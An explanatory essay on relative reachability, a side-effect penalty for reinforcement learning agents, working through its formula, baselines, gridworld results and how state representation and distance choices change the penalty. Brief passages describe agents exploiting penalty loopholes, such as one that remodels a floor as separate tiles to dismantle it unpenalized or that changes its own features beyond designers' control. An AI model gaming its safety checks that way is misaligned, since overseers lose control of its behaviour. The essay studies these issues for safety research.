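# State representation and irreversibility assumptions in relative reachability penalties

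## Relative reachability and what it takes as given

Relative reachability is a penalty added to an artificial agent's existing reward. The agent loses points for every state of the world that has become harder to reach than it would have been had the agent done nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed the measure at DeepMind in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, and revised it in 2019. Researchers still refer to it. For example, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, cite it as a precedent for their scheme for rating how far a user can undo what a tool-using AI agent has done.

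### The vase and the omelette

Suppose a designer rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward doesn't include the vase, so the robot has no reason to take extra steps to avoid it. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) point out that such an objective can amount to indifference towards everything it leaves out. They consider writing every constraint by hand too laborious and too brittle to scale. It would be better to have a general term that makes the robot careful even with objects the designer didn't think of.

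Side effects are hard to identify by irreversibility alone. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, and a broken egg is as permanent as a broken vase. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, defines a side effect as a disruption that the agent did not need to cause to achieve its objective. By this definition, breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot could have gone around it, while breaking the eggs is a necessary part of the task.

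A strict rule against irreversible actions would therefore forbid making the omelette no matter how much anyone wanted it. Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty instead because the agent can weigh it against its reward. They hope the penalty will outweigh the small gain from a shortcut through the vase but not the large gain from a finished omelette.

### The formula

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent in reinforcement learning (training by reward). At each time step $t$ the agent is in some state $s_t$ from a set $S$. It picks an action, receives a reward $r_t$ and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. One of the available actions is a "noop", which means doing nothing. The agent with a side-effect penalty then maximises

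$$r_t - \beta \cdot d(s_t; s'_t)$$

Here $s'_t$ is the baseline state, and $d$ measures how far the current state deviates from it. The weight $\beta$ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of deviation. At $\beta = 0$ the agent is an ordinary reward maximiser, and at a very large $\beta$ it will hardly act. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found that most proposals in this literature have this form and differ in the baseline, the deviation measure or the scale. Relative reachability is one choice of $d$.

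It rests on a simpler quantity, the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps it takes to get from $x$ to $y$. The reachability discount factor $\gamma_r$ is a number up to 1 that shrinks reachability for each step needed. We set it to 1 for now, so delay does not reduce reachability. $R(x;y)$ is then the highest probability, over all policies, of ever getting from $x$ to $y$. In a deterministic environment, $R(x;y)$ is 1 if some policy gets from $x$ to $y$ and 0 otherwise.

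Relative reachability compares these numbers from two starting points, the state the agent is in and the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\bigl(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\bigr)$$

The penalty is the average drop in reachability across all states $s$ in $S$. The drop is how much less reachable $s$ is from the current state than from the baseline, or zero if $s$ is no less reachable. (The 2018 version summed the drops instead of averaging them and called $R$ "coverage".) Because $R$ takes the maximum over policies, it measures what the agent could do if it tried. The agent is therefore penalized for making a state less reachable even if it never intended to visit that state.

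### One broken vase, or a hundred

A simpler candidate for $d$, from earlier work on reversible behaviour, checks only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, which gives a penalty of $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$. Krakovna and colleagues call this the unreachability measure and object that it saturates. If the agent breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the baseline and the penalty is at its maximum, so breaking ninety-nine more adds nothing. Krakovna calls this the "what the hell effect". Once the cooking robot has broken its first egg, it can break every vase in the kitchen without further penalty. Checking the reachability of all states removes the problem, because each further breakage makes more states unreachable.

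The paper's appendix works this out for a world with two vases and four states, where the agent can break either vase but can't repair them. The table gives $R$ from the state in each row to the state in each column, with $\gamma_r = 1$.

| From | to both whole | to only vase 1 broken | to only vase 2 broken | to both broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both whole | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| only vase 1 broken | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
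| only vase 2 broken | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent has broken vase 1, it can no longer reach two of the four states (both whole, and only vase 2 broken). Against a baseline with both vases whole, the penalty is therefore 1/2. If the baseline is instead one in which vase 2 would have broken, subtracting the second row from the third gives 0, −1, 1 and 0. The maximum in the formula turns the −1 into 0, so the penalty is 1/4, and the agent gets no credit for being able to reach a state that the baseline could not.

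If the agent then breaks vase 2 as well, the same formula gives a penalty of 3/4 against the baseline with both vases whole, and 1/4 against a baseline with one broken. Breaking the second vase therefore adds 1/4 to the penalty, whereas the unreachability measure would have added nothing.

But the penalty does not grow in proportion to the number of vases broken. However many such vases there are, breaking $k$ of them incurs a penalty of $1 - 2^{-k}$ against a baseline with all of them whole. The first vase adds 1/2, the tenth adds about a thousandth, and the last ninety-nine of a hundred together add slightly less than 1/2. The penalty always rises, as Krakovna and colleagues wanted, but an agent that has broken ten vases can incur little further penalty, nearly as little as under the old measure. This is because the measure counts whole configurations of the room, weighted equally, instead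 of counting vases.

The measure $d$ has no notion of a necessary effect, so whether the robot breaks an egg to make an omelette depends on the reward and $\beta$. Replacing vase 2 with an egg changes none of the numbers in the table. Suppose the omelette earns 50 points, walking around the vase loses 2, and the penalty is applied once, at the end. A robot that cooks and spares the vase gets $48 - \beta/2$, one that cooks and smashes it gets $50 - 3\beta/4$, and one that stays idle gets 0. Cooking and sparing the vase scores highest if $\beta$ lies between 8 and 96. Below that range the robot smashes the vase, and above it the robot stays idle. If the omelette earned only 5 points, no value of $\beta$ would make the robot cook and also spare the vase.

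### Three baselines

The most obvious baseline is the starting state, which the designer usually knows. But this baseline makes the agent responsible for everything that happens in the world. In one of the paper's examples, a person in a conveyor-belt restaurant is about to eat a dish of sushi. Eating it is irreversible, so an agent that compares the present with the starting state has an incentive to take the sushi away, which the paper calls interference.

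The inaction baseline avoids that problem. It is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would still have eaten the sushi, so the agent is not penalized for it. Using this baseline requires simulating events that never took place. It can also lead to a problem the paper calls offsetting. In the paper's example, a vase on a conveyor belt is about to fall, and the designer rewards the agent for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken. Some penalties therefore give the agent a reason to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Whether relative reachability has this flaw depends on its discount factor and how it treats gains.

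Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. At every step, it compares the agent's action with doing nothing from the previous state onwards. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent has no reason to put it back. But sometimes an agent should undo the effects of its actions. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping on a windy day, when the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the door is closed again. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty. The baseline also fails when doing nothing would be disastrous. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so an agent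 driving it receives no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats.

Turner and colleagues interpret each of the three baselines as an assumption about how the world came to suit the people in it: its initial state was already in good order, the processes under way at the start will bring about good order, or those processes keep readjusting to what the agent does. This interpretation seems right, and it means that a baseline already includes a guess about what people want. Outside toy worlds, the baseline may also be unclear. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Krakovna conceded that "doing nothing" has no good definition in the real world.

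### The gridworld tests

The 2019 revision compares these choices in gridworlds, small worlds of square cells in which the agent moves one cell at a time. In every test, the agent learns by tabular Q-learning, keeping a table of running estimates of how good each action is in each state. It trains for 10,000 episodes, each a single run from the start. The share of random exploratory moves falls steadily from all to none over the first 9,000 episodes, and for the last 1,000 the agent does what it has learned. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 random seeds. For each penalty in each world, they tried eight values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. They built up the estimates of $R$ from the moves the agent had actually made, but gave the agent a perfect simulator for the outcomes of doing nothing.

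"Performance" here is a score that the agent never sees. It follows Leike and colleagues, who gave each of their gridworlds a hidden function for what the designer really wants. The revision rescales this function so that 1 stands for the desired behaviour and 0 for the unsafe one. The search over $\beta$ also uses the hidden score, so the results show each penalty at its best, with a weight chosen using knowledge of the desired behaviour.

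In the Box environment, the agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can no longer move it, and a slightly longer route leaves the box movable. An agent without any penalty scores 0. An agent with the unreachability penalty also scores 0, because the agent and the box can never both return to where they began on either route, so the penalty is always at its maximum. Relative reachability scores close to 1 with all three baselines. This result is the clearest evidence for measuring the reachability of all states instead of just one.

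The other two worlds, Sushi and Vase, test for bad incentives that a penalty might introduce, so an agent without a penalty already does well there (0.8 and 0.98). In Sushi, relative reachability scores 0 with the starting-state baseline, as expected from the interference argument, and scores nearly perfectly with the other two baselines. Unreachability with the starting-state baseline passes only because the starting state is out of reach whatever the agent does, so the penalty never varies. Across all three worlds, the stepwise baseline works with every version of relative reachability, while the inaction baseline works only with the version that has $\gamma_r = 1$ and ignores gains.

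These worlds are small enough to compute $R$ between all pairs of states, which is infeasible in much larger ones. Their states are also already defined.

### What has to come from outside

Besides a baseline and a value for $\beta$, somebody has to supply five more things before the formula yields a number.

1. The set of states $S$. The two-vase world has four states because its designers recorded which vase is broken. Had they recorded only how many are broken, there would be three, and breaking vase 1 where vase 2 would have broken anyway would cost 0 instead of 1/4.
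2. A test of sameness, to settle when the agent has reached a state again. The basic formula demands the identical state. A variant gives partial credit for a near match, and then needs a measure of how near.
3. The discount factor $\gamma_r$, which decides whether a state that the agent can recover slowly counts as partly lost.
4. The weights. Dividing by $|S|$ gives every state an equal say, so that losing the state with both vases whole costs as much as losing any other.
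5. The rule that only losses count. The maximum with 0 discards every gain, so an agent that opens up a thousand new states while closing one pays for the one.

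## Which differences between states count

The relative reachability formula does not specify what counts as a state. In the two-vase world, the state includes the condition of each vase but not the colour of the walls, the time of day or the air in the room. In a real kitchen, a designer has to decide what to include, and the penalty depends on that decision. The penalty for the same broken window can be almost zero or almost the maximum, depending on how finely the designer describes the shards.

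To isolate this choice from the others, this section sets $\gamma_r = 1$, so delay does not reduce reachability, and counts a state as reached only if the agent reaches it exactly. The worked examples with gas, histories, windows, lamps and clocks use invented numbers. The box and sushi examples at the end come from real experiments.

### From particles to features

Krakovna starts with microstates, which are complete physical descriptions of the world down to each particle. The microstate determines what the agent observes, such as the pixels from its camera. A state representation then groups these observations into macrostates, and observations in the same macrostate count as the same state. A designer can also use a featurization, which builds the representation from separate features, such as "vase intact" and "door open", so that each combination of values is one macrostate. Krakovna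 defines the penalty over macrostates, so the $S$ in the formula is a set of macrostates.

Each step in the chain depends only on the one before it, so information lost at one step can't be recovered later. If two microstates produce the same pixels, no later step can distinguish them. This loss is often desirable. A camera doesn't record the positions of air molecules, so an agent that relies on one will treat all arrangements of the air as the same, much as people do.

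A state representation built only from camera images misses a colourless poisonous gas. Suppose a room has a vase, whole or broken, and air, clean or poisoned, which makes four states. An agent that releases gas it can't remove can no longer reach the two states with clean air, so its penalty is 1/2. If the states come from the camera image alone, there are only two, vase whole and vase broken. Both are still reachable after the release, so the penalty is 0. Krakovna gives poisonous gas as a reason not to limit an agent's senses to what people can perceive.

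The formula also needs a meaning for "reaching" a macrostate. The natural one is that the agent has reached a macrostate once it is in any of the microstates that belong to it. For a group of microstates $A$, and with delay costing nothing,

$$R(x;A) = \max_{\pi}\ \Pr\bigl(\text{an agent that starts in } x \text{ and follows } \pi \text{ ever enters } A\bigr)$$

A group of states is at least as reachable as its most reachable member, since reaching that member also reaches the group. But a coarser representation doesn't always lower the penalty, because merging states also changes how many there are to average over. In the window example below, merging raises the penalty.

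### One state for everything, or one for every arrangement of the air

The coarsest representation puts every microstate into a single macrostate. The agent is always in that state, so $R$ is 1 everywhere and every difference in the formula is 0. The agent could burn the kitchen down without any penalty. Nobody proposes this representation, but it shows why designers can't simply leave out detail whenever they are in doubt.

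At the other extreme, every microstate counts as a separate state. In his 2018 blog post *Worrying about the Vase*, Alex Turner argued that the measure would then fail in the real world, even with a perfect simulator of the universe and unlimited computing power. Because entropy tends to increase, an agent may never be able to return to exactly the same configuration of the universe. Turner added that Krakovna and colleagues weren't suggesting anyone implement the idealized measure literally, and asked which level of abstraction people care about.

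A robot that crosses a room warms and stirs the air, and nothing it does later will put each molecule back. Standing still also changes the air irreversibly, because the robot's electronics give off heat. Krakovna calls this the problem of a chaotic world, in which every action, including inaction, is irreversible and each course of events leads to different states from every other. If no state on one course can be reached from any other course, then any action other than waiting makes every state that waiting would have led to unreachable.

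Lindner and colleagues point out that many real environments are chaotic, meaning that tiny disturbances grow into large differences. Any action will therefore lead to a state fundamentally unlike the baseline, whether that is the ordinary inaction baseline or the stepwise one. Because every action is heavily penalized, an agent with a large weight on the penalty does nothing. If the designer lowers the weight until the agent starts to act, the agent can also do damage, because the penalty for damage is the same as the penalty for stirring the air.

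They add that if only unusual actions have chaotic effects, such as firing a weapon, the agent can avoid them and still do its work. If ordinary movement has chaotic effects, the agent can't do anything useful. The problem is worse for an agent with a powerful physics engine, because it can foresee more of the differences its movements will cause and so has more to be penalized for. Removing the engine would be a poor remedy, since an agent can't avoid side effects it can't predict.

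A better remedy is to describe the world more coarsely. Lindner and colleagues credit this advice to Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, and give the example of an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop, which would do better to model broad groups of customers than each customer separately. They see two remaining problems. First, chaos can affect coarse features too. An agent's movements might change next month's weather, and "raining" is an ordinary feature. Usually nobody would mind a different spell of rain, but a hurricane would matter. Second, an advanced system might do better by changing its own features, and its designers would then no longer control how fine they are.

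Turner's post on whitelisting, a different penalty, contains an example of that second problem. A whitelisting agent keeps track of what each object around it is and is penalized for any change that isn't on a list of permitted ones. In 100 randomly generated gridworlds, at reasonable levels of sensor noise, such an agent completed every level without a single side effect, while an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. However, the simulation supplied the division into objects, so the result doesn't show where that division would come from in practice. The division might also change. Turner imagines an agent whose list doesn't permit breaking up a tile floor. If the agent later comes to model the floor as many separate tiles, removing them no longer counts as breaking anything up, so it can dismantle the floor without penalty.

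### Forty histories

A small example shows what happens to relative reachability when the description of the world is so detailed that every sequence of actions leads to a different state. An agent acts three times, and each time it can wait, scratch the floor or smash the vase. Smashing a vase that is already in pieces scatters the pieces further. Each state corresponds to one full history. There is one history with no actions, 3 with one action, 9 with two and 27 with three, so there are 40 states.

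An agent that scratches the floor first can reach only the 13 histories that begin with a scratch, including its current one. If it had waited, it could have reached the 13 that begin with waiting. The two groups don't overlap, so compared with waiting, the agent has lost 13 of the 40 states, and its penalty is 13/40. If it smashes the vase first, it also loses the 13 histories that begin with waiting, so its penalty is also 13/40.

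The penalty of 13/40 follows from the number of actions and steps, not from what happens to the floor or the vase. With ten steps instead of three, it would be just under 1/3 for both scratching and smashing. The penalty also depends on when the agent acts. If the agent waits first and smashes the vase at the second step, the penalty is 4/40. If it holds off until the last step, the penalty is 1/40, because fewer histories are still reachable by then. With the starting state as the baseline, even waiting is penalized. All 40 histories are reachable from the start, but only 13 are reachable after any first action, so scratching, smashing and waiting each receive a penalty of 27/40.

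The same 40 histories can be sorted into two groups, those in which the vase is still whole and those in which it isn't. An agent that has waited or scratched the floor can reach both groups, since it is already in the first and can smash the vase later. An agent that has smashed the vase can reach only the second group. With the two groups as the states, the penalty is 0 for scratching and 1/2 for smashing. Grouping doesn't make any exact history easier to recover, and the agent still can't undo the scratch. Scratching has no penalty because the agent can still reach some history with a whole vase.

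This is also Krakovna's answer to the problem of a chaotic world. An agent there cannot keep everything reversible, but it may still be able to keep options open. For example, it can preserve the option of having a vase in the room, even if the room with the vase is physically different on every course of events. The published method measures the reachability of single states, but Krakovna said in the AXRP interview that one can apply the same idea to sets of states.

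Grouping states into sets doesn't solve the problem by itself, however. In the example, smashing the vase got a larger penalty than scratching the floor because the groups were defined by the condition of the vase and not the floor. Suppose the designer uses both, which gives four groups, one for each combination of a whole or broken vase and a clean or scratched floor. An agent that scratches the floor first can no longer reach the two groups with a clean floor, and an agent that smashes the vase first can no longer reach the two with a whole vase. Each gets a penalty of 1/2, so smashing is again penalized no more than scratching.

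| States in the formula | Penalty for scratching first | Penalty for smashing first |
|---|---|---|
| one state for everything | 0 | 0 |
| full histories (40) | 13/40 | 13/40 |
| vase whole or broken (2) | 0 | 1/2 |
| vase and floor together (4) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Including every possible set of histories to avoid choosing among them doesn't help either. There are about a trillion such sets, and most contain histories of every kind, so an agent can reach them whatever it has done. The average loss is about 0.00012 for both scratching and smashing. The set of histories with a whole vase counts for one trillionth of the total. The third row of the table gives the answer most people would want, but it does so because somebody already knew that a vase matters and a scratch doesn't.

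### A vase with two conditions and a window with a hundred

Relative reachability went wrong in the last example because everything was irreversible. It can also go wrong just because the representation has more states for one thing than for another, even if people recognize everything in it.

Suppose a room contains a vase and a window. The vase can be whole or broken. The window can be intact or broken in one of 99 patterns, which gives it 100 possible conditions. Together they have 200 possible states. Both start undamaged, and the agent can reach all 200 states from there. If the agent does nothing, the room stays as it is.

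Breaking the vase makes every state with a whole vase unreachable. There are 100 such states, one for each condition of the window, so the penalty is 0.5.

The penalty for breaking the window depends on what the agent can do with the pieces. If it can turn any broken pattern into any other, say by pushing the shards around, it loses only the two states with an intact window, one for each condition of the vase, and the penalty is 0.01. If the pattern is permanent, like cracks in a pane that stays in its frame, the agent can reach only 2 of the 200 states, and the penalty is 0.99. If the designer records only whether the window is intact or broken, and not the pattern, the room has four states and breaking the window carries the same penalty as breaking the vase.

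| Description of the broken window | Breaking the vase | Breaking the window |
|---|---|---|
| 99 patterns, any of which can become any other | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 99 patterns, each permanent | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| one condition, "broken" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Window owners would see little difference between these cases, but the vase's penalty is fifty times the window's in the first row, while the window's penalty is about twice the vase's in the second. Merging the 99 patterns raises the window's penalty in the first case and lowers it in the second, so we cannot correct for the level of detail by assuming that it always shifts the penalty in the same direction.

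The cause is the equal weight that the formula gives to every state. A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), clarifies what that weight means. It starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that has broken a vase, for example, can't put flowers in it. The paper therefore proposes rewarding the agent for being able to carry out an unknown later task. Each possible task is to reach one particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. In deterministic worlds, adding a baseline to this reward gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

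In the room with the window, this means that 198 of the 200 equally likely later tasks require a particular pattern of broken glass, and only two require an intact window. It is hard to think of anyone who would assign tasks in those proportions. The 2020 paper defends its use of simple tasks on the ground that more complex ones often break down into simple ones. For example, an agent that has spared two vases can also do a task that needs both. That seems a fair argument that the list of tasks is broad enough, but it gives no reason to think that the proportions are right, and they cause the whole problem in this example.

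Choosing a different $\beta$, the weight of the whole penalty, doesn't fix this. Suppose the robot that makes an omelette for 50 points has an egg in place of the vase, with the same two conditions, and can save 2 points by taking a shortcut that breaks the window. As before, the penalty applies once, at the end. If the broken patterns can turn into one another, the penalty before weighting is 0.5 for cooking and 0.505 for cooking and breaking the window. The robot therefore gets $48 - 0.5\beta$ if it cooks and spares the window, $50 - 0.505\beta$ if it cooks and breaks it, and 0 if it stays idle. Sparing the window beats breaking it only if $\beta$ is above 400, but cooking without breaking it beats idleness only if $\beta$ is below 96, so no value of $\beta$ makes the robot cook and spare the window.

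If each pattern is permanent, breaking the window after the egg brings the total to 0.995 instead, and any $\beta$ between about 4 and 96 produces the desired behaviour. So whether a workable $\beta$ exists can depend on whether shards of glass stay where they fall. This is because $\beta$ multiplies every loss by the same number, so it can make the agent more or less careful overall but can't change how much the window counts relative to the egg. Changing that requires merging states or giving them different weights.

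### Details that do no harm, and details that do

Irrelevant detail does not always distort the penalty. If the two-vase world also contains a lamp that the agent can switch to any of five settings at any time, there are 20 states instead of 4. Breaking vase 1 then makes 10 of the 20 states unreachable instead of 2 of the 4, because each lost state appears once for each lamp setting. The penalty is 1/2 in both cases.

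This holds for any feature the agent can freely reset without disturbing anything else. If such a feature has $k$ values, every state $y$ becomes $k$ states $(y, c)$, one for each value $c$. Each $(y, c)$ is exactly as reachable as $y$, since the agent can go to $y$ and then set the feature to $c$. Each loss in the sum therefore appears $k$ times, and the formula divides by $k$ times as many states, so the two factors cancel. The argument assumes that delay doesn't lower reachability, since walking over to the lamp takes time.

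The agent doesn't even have to control the feature. If the lamp changes by itself and keeps returning to every setting, the agent can go to $y$ and wait for the right one.

A clock is different because it runs in one direction. Suppose each state of the two-vase world also includes a clock reading from 1 to 10, which makes 40 states. The clock moves on by one with every action, and nothing happens after 10. An agent that breaks vase 1 just as the clock reaches 2 can no longer reach 17 states that it could have reached by doing nothing, so its penalty is 17/40, or 0.425. If it breaks the vase just as the clock reaches 9, it loses access to only 3 states, and the penalty is 0.075. The damage to the vase is the same, but the later penalty is smaller because states with earlier clock readings are out of reach whether or not the agent broke anything. These states add nothing to the loss but still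 count in the average, and by the time the clock reads 9 they make up most of the total.

Whether a detail can return to an earlier value matters more than how much detail the state includes. The lamp adds states without changing the penalty, while the clock distorts the penalty even though it is a single, well-understood feature. The exact histories in the earlier example are an extreme version of the clock's problem, since they record everything that has happened so far.

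### The box and the sushi

Details of this kind affected the published experiments, even though the Box and Sushi gridworlds are tiny and their states contain little that seems irrelevant. The state in Box includes the agent's position, and the state in Sushi also includes how far the conveyor belt has moved. These two details make the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does, which keeps the unreachability penalty at its maximum throughout.

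In Box, an agent that takes the careful route and pushes the box to the right can later walk around and push it back. This leaves the agent on the other side of the box from where it began, so it hasn't restored the starting state even though the box is back in place. The agent's own position therefore explains the gap in the 2019 scores, which are 0 for unreachability and close to 1 for relative reachability.

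The 2018 version of the experiments shows the same pattern in raw points. The agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move, and the hidden score took off another 10 if the box ended up in a corner. The careful route scored 43 and the short one 35. Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability scored 43 for values of $\beta$ between 0.05 and 2. The penalty for being unable to return to the start did not produce the careful behaviour at any value they tried. With small values the agent always put the box in the corner, and with large ones its behaviour hadn't settled after 20,000 episodes.

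Suppose the experiment used a different notion of state, and the penalty checked only whether the agent can get the box back to its original cell, wherever the agent itself ends up. The agent can do this after the careful route but not after the short one, so the penalty would be 0 for the careful route and 1 for the short one. The agent should then take the careful route, without any need to count all the other states. The simpler measure therefore failed partly because of how the experiment defined a state, which makes the Box result weaker evidence for relative reachability than it looks. The argument about one vase or a hundred is unaffected, because once a task requires some permanent change to the thing the penalty tracks, a penalty based on a single target is at its maximum however the designer describes the world.

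In the 2021 AXRP interview, Krakovna granted that the Box result might be called an artefact of the toy environment, but thought it pointed to something important, which is that irreversibility comes in degrees. A box against a wall has lost some of its freedom to move, and a box in a corner has lost all of it. An agent that compares many states will detect this difference, which an agent that checks only the starting state would miss. That seems right, and it is a reason to compare many states even where a well-chosen single target would be enough.

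Leaving out the agent's position is not enough by itself. Krakovna and colleagues also tested a penalty based on plain distance, which adds up how far the agent and the object are from their baseline positions, horizontally and vertically. It failed in Box, and in much the same way when they used only the object's position. Pushing the box down towards the corner moves it as far as pushing it right. The agent could in principle reduce the penalty on the careful route by going round and pushing the box back, but getting to the other side takes four moves, and in four moves it can reach the goal. The features were relevant this time, but the measure failed because it did not account for which changes the agent could reverse.

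In Sushi, the agent's position combines with the timing of the belt, which moves one cell after every action. Even if the agent takes the sushi off the belt, it can't return to the state where the dish is at the start of the belt and the agent is in its original place. Here the effect makes the simpler measure, unreachability, look better than it is. With the starting-state baseline, the unreachability penalty passes, while relative reachability scores 0, compared with 0.8 for an agent with no penalty.

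DeepMind's 2019 summary of the experiments, *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, says that the penalty passes "arguably, for the wrong reason", since a constant penalty merely penalizes movement. In the interview, Krakovna called the result an artefact of the gridworld that doesn't properly demonstrate the incentive to interfere. The result also changed between versions of the gridworld. In the 2018 version, which had no goal or reward, the agent with the corresponding penalty removed the sushi and failed. According to DeepMind, the missing reward caused convergence problems, so the researchers added a goal, and the penalty passed in the new version.

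A coarser notion of state would change the outcome here too, but in the opposite direction from Box. Suppose the penalty compared the present with the start by checking only whether the agent can still reach some state with uneaten sushi. The penalty would be 0 if the agent takes the dish away and 1 if it lets the person eat, which would give the agent a clear reason to take the sushi. Ignoring the agent's position and the progress of the belt would therefore reverse both of the simple penalty's results, so that it passes in Box and fails here.

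## How distance and delay become a loss

With the settings used so far, a vase that a robot breaks and glues back together counts as a total loss, because the cracked vase is a different state from the intact one. A vase that the robot could replace only after fifty years counts as no loss, because the replacement would arrive eventually. Most people would put both cases somewhere in between. The method allows for this with a similarity distance δ, which gives partial credit for a near match, and a discount factor $\gamma_r$, which reduces the credit for each step of delay. Both work through exponentials, so both depend on units that the designer has to choose.

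### Credit for a near match

In a large world, an agent may be unable to reach a given state but able to reach similar ones. Krakovna and colleagues therefore define a second kind of reachability. When delay costs nothing, it is

$$R_\delta(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\ \lim_{k\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\delta(X_k,\,y)}\right]$$

Here $X_k$ is the state after the agent starts in $x$ and follows policy $\pi$ for $k$ steps. The distance $\delta(X_k, y)$ is 0 if that state is the target $y$, and it grows as the two become less alike. The exponential turns the distance into a score, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0.37 for a distance of 1, and almost 0 for a very large distance. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the score over random outcomes, the limit gives its long-run value, and the maximum selects the best policy. $R_\delta$ therefore measures how closely the agent can match $y$ in the long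 run.

Suppose a vase can be intact, in shards or glued. The robot can break it and glue the shards, but it can't remove the cracks. If only an exact match counts, breaking the vase makes one of the three states unreachable, so the loss for the intact state is 1 and the penalty is 1/3.

Now suppose the distance between the glued vase and the intact one is 0.1. After breaking the vase, the robot can still reach the glued state, which scores $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.90. The loss for the intact state is about 0.10, and the penalty is about 0.03. If the distance is 3, the glued state scores only 0.05. The loss is 0.95 and the penalty is about 0.32, nearly as high as if the robot had no glue.

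A distance of 0.1 might suit a vase that holds umbrellas, while a distance of 3 might suit a museum piece, even though the two vases could be physically identical. Krakovna and colleagues leave δ open, so someone has to specify it by hand or learn it from data. Stuart Armstrong's example of a bucket of water, which Krakovna recalled in the AXRP interview, raises the same difficulty, because spilling the bucket into a swimming pool matters only if the water was special.

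The scale of δ matters too. If the designer multiplies every distance by ten, the ranking of states by similarity stays the same, but the loss for the umbrella vase rises from 0.10 to 0.63. The exponential also flattens at large distances. If a glued museum piece is at distance 3 from the original and the same piece ground to powder is at distance 30, the losses are 0.95 and 1.00. An agent that has already done the first kind of damage therefore adds only 0.05 to the loss for the intact state by doing the second.

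### Arriving at a state and staying there

When delay does cost something, the similarity version becomes

$$R_\delta(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\ \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-\gamma_r)\,\gamma_r^{\,k}\ \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\delta(X_k,\,y)}\right]$$

The factors $(1-\gamma_r)\gamma_r^k$ add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the scores at every step, with the most weight on the earliest steps. Counting exact reachability, there are four definitions.

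| | Only an exact match counts | A near match earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Delay costs nothing ($\gamma_r = 1$) | highest probability of ever reaching $y$ | best match to $y$ in the long run |
| Delay costs something ($\gamma_r < 1$) | highest expected value of $\gamma_r^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps to $y$ | highest weighted average of the match to $y$ over time |

Krakovna and colleagues link them with three propositions. The first is that, in the left column, the discounted definition approaches the undiscounted one as $\gamma_r$ approaches 1. This is because $\gamma_r^N$ approaches 1 if the agent arrives after a finite number of steps and stays at 0 if it never arrives. The second is the same claim for the right column. As $\gamma_r$ approaches 1, the weights spread over more steps, so any fixed stretch at the beginning matters less and the average approaches the long-run score.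 The proof assumes that the score converges.

The third proposition links the columns. Let δ be 0 if two states are identical and infinite otherwise. The score is then $e^{-\infty} = 0$ until the agent reaches $y$, and $e^0 = 1$ from then on. If the agent arrives after $N$ steps, the only weights left in the sum are those from step $N$ onwards:

$$(1-\gamma_r)\left(\gamma_r^{N} + \gamma_r^{N+1} + \gamma_r^{N+2} + \dots\right) = \gamma_r^{N}$$

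This is exact reachability again, so the all-or-nothing distance turns the general formula back into the original one.

The last step assumes that the agent stays in $y$ once it gets there. The sum counts time spent at or near the target, while exact reachability counts only the first arrival. The two can differ a great deal in worlds that keep changing.

In the two-vase world with a lamp that cycles through five settings by itself, exact reachability gives a penalty of 1/2 for breaking a vase. The similarity formula with the all-or-nothing distance gives a state such as "both vases whole, lamp on setting 3" a reachability of about 1/5 when $\gamma_r$ is close to 1, because the lamp is on setting 3 a fifth of the time. Every loss shrinks in the same proportion, so the penalty for breaking a vase drops to about 1/10.

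With the one-way clock, crediting time spent in a state is an improvement because the penalty for breaking a vase no longer shrinks as the clock runs. Exact reachability gave a penalty of 0.425 for breaking a vase early and 0.075 for breaking it late. Under the undiscounted similarity formula, states with readings from 1 to 9 have a reachability of 0 because none of them lasts. Only the four states with the final reading contribute to the penalty. Breaking vase 1 makes two of those four unreachable whenever it happens, so the penalty is 2/40, or 0.05, both early and late. Averaging over the 36 passing states still makes the penalty smaller.

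### A distance summed over particles

With a good distance measure, the designer still has to choose a state representation. Suppose the designer kept the complete physical description of the room and added up how far each particle is from its place in the target state. The exponential keeps the penalty for small differences low, but the differences in the air are not small.

Suppose that, whatever the agent does, the air adds about 1,000 units to the distance between the room's current state and any target, and that a broken vase adds 1 unit to the distance from a target with a whole one. Such a target then scores at most $e^{-1000}$ if the vase is whole and $e^{-1001}$ if it is broken, a difference of less than $10^{-400}$. Representing the air in this much detail therefore makes the penalty for any action almost zero, whereas it made every action's penalty large when only exact matches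 counted.

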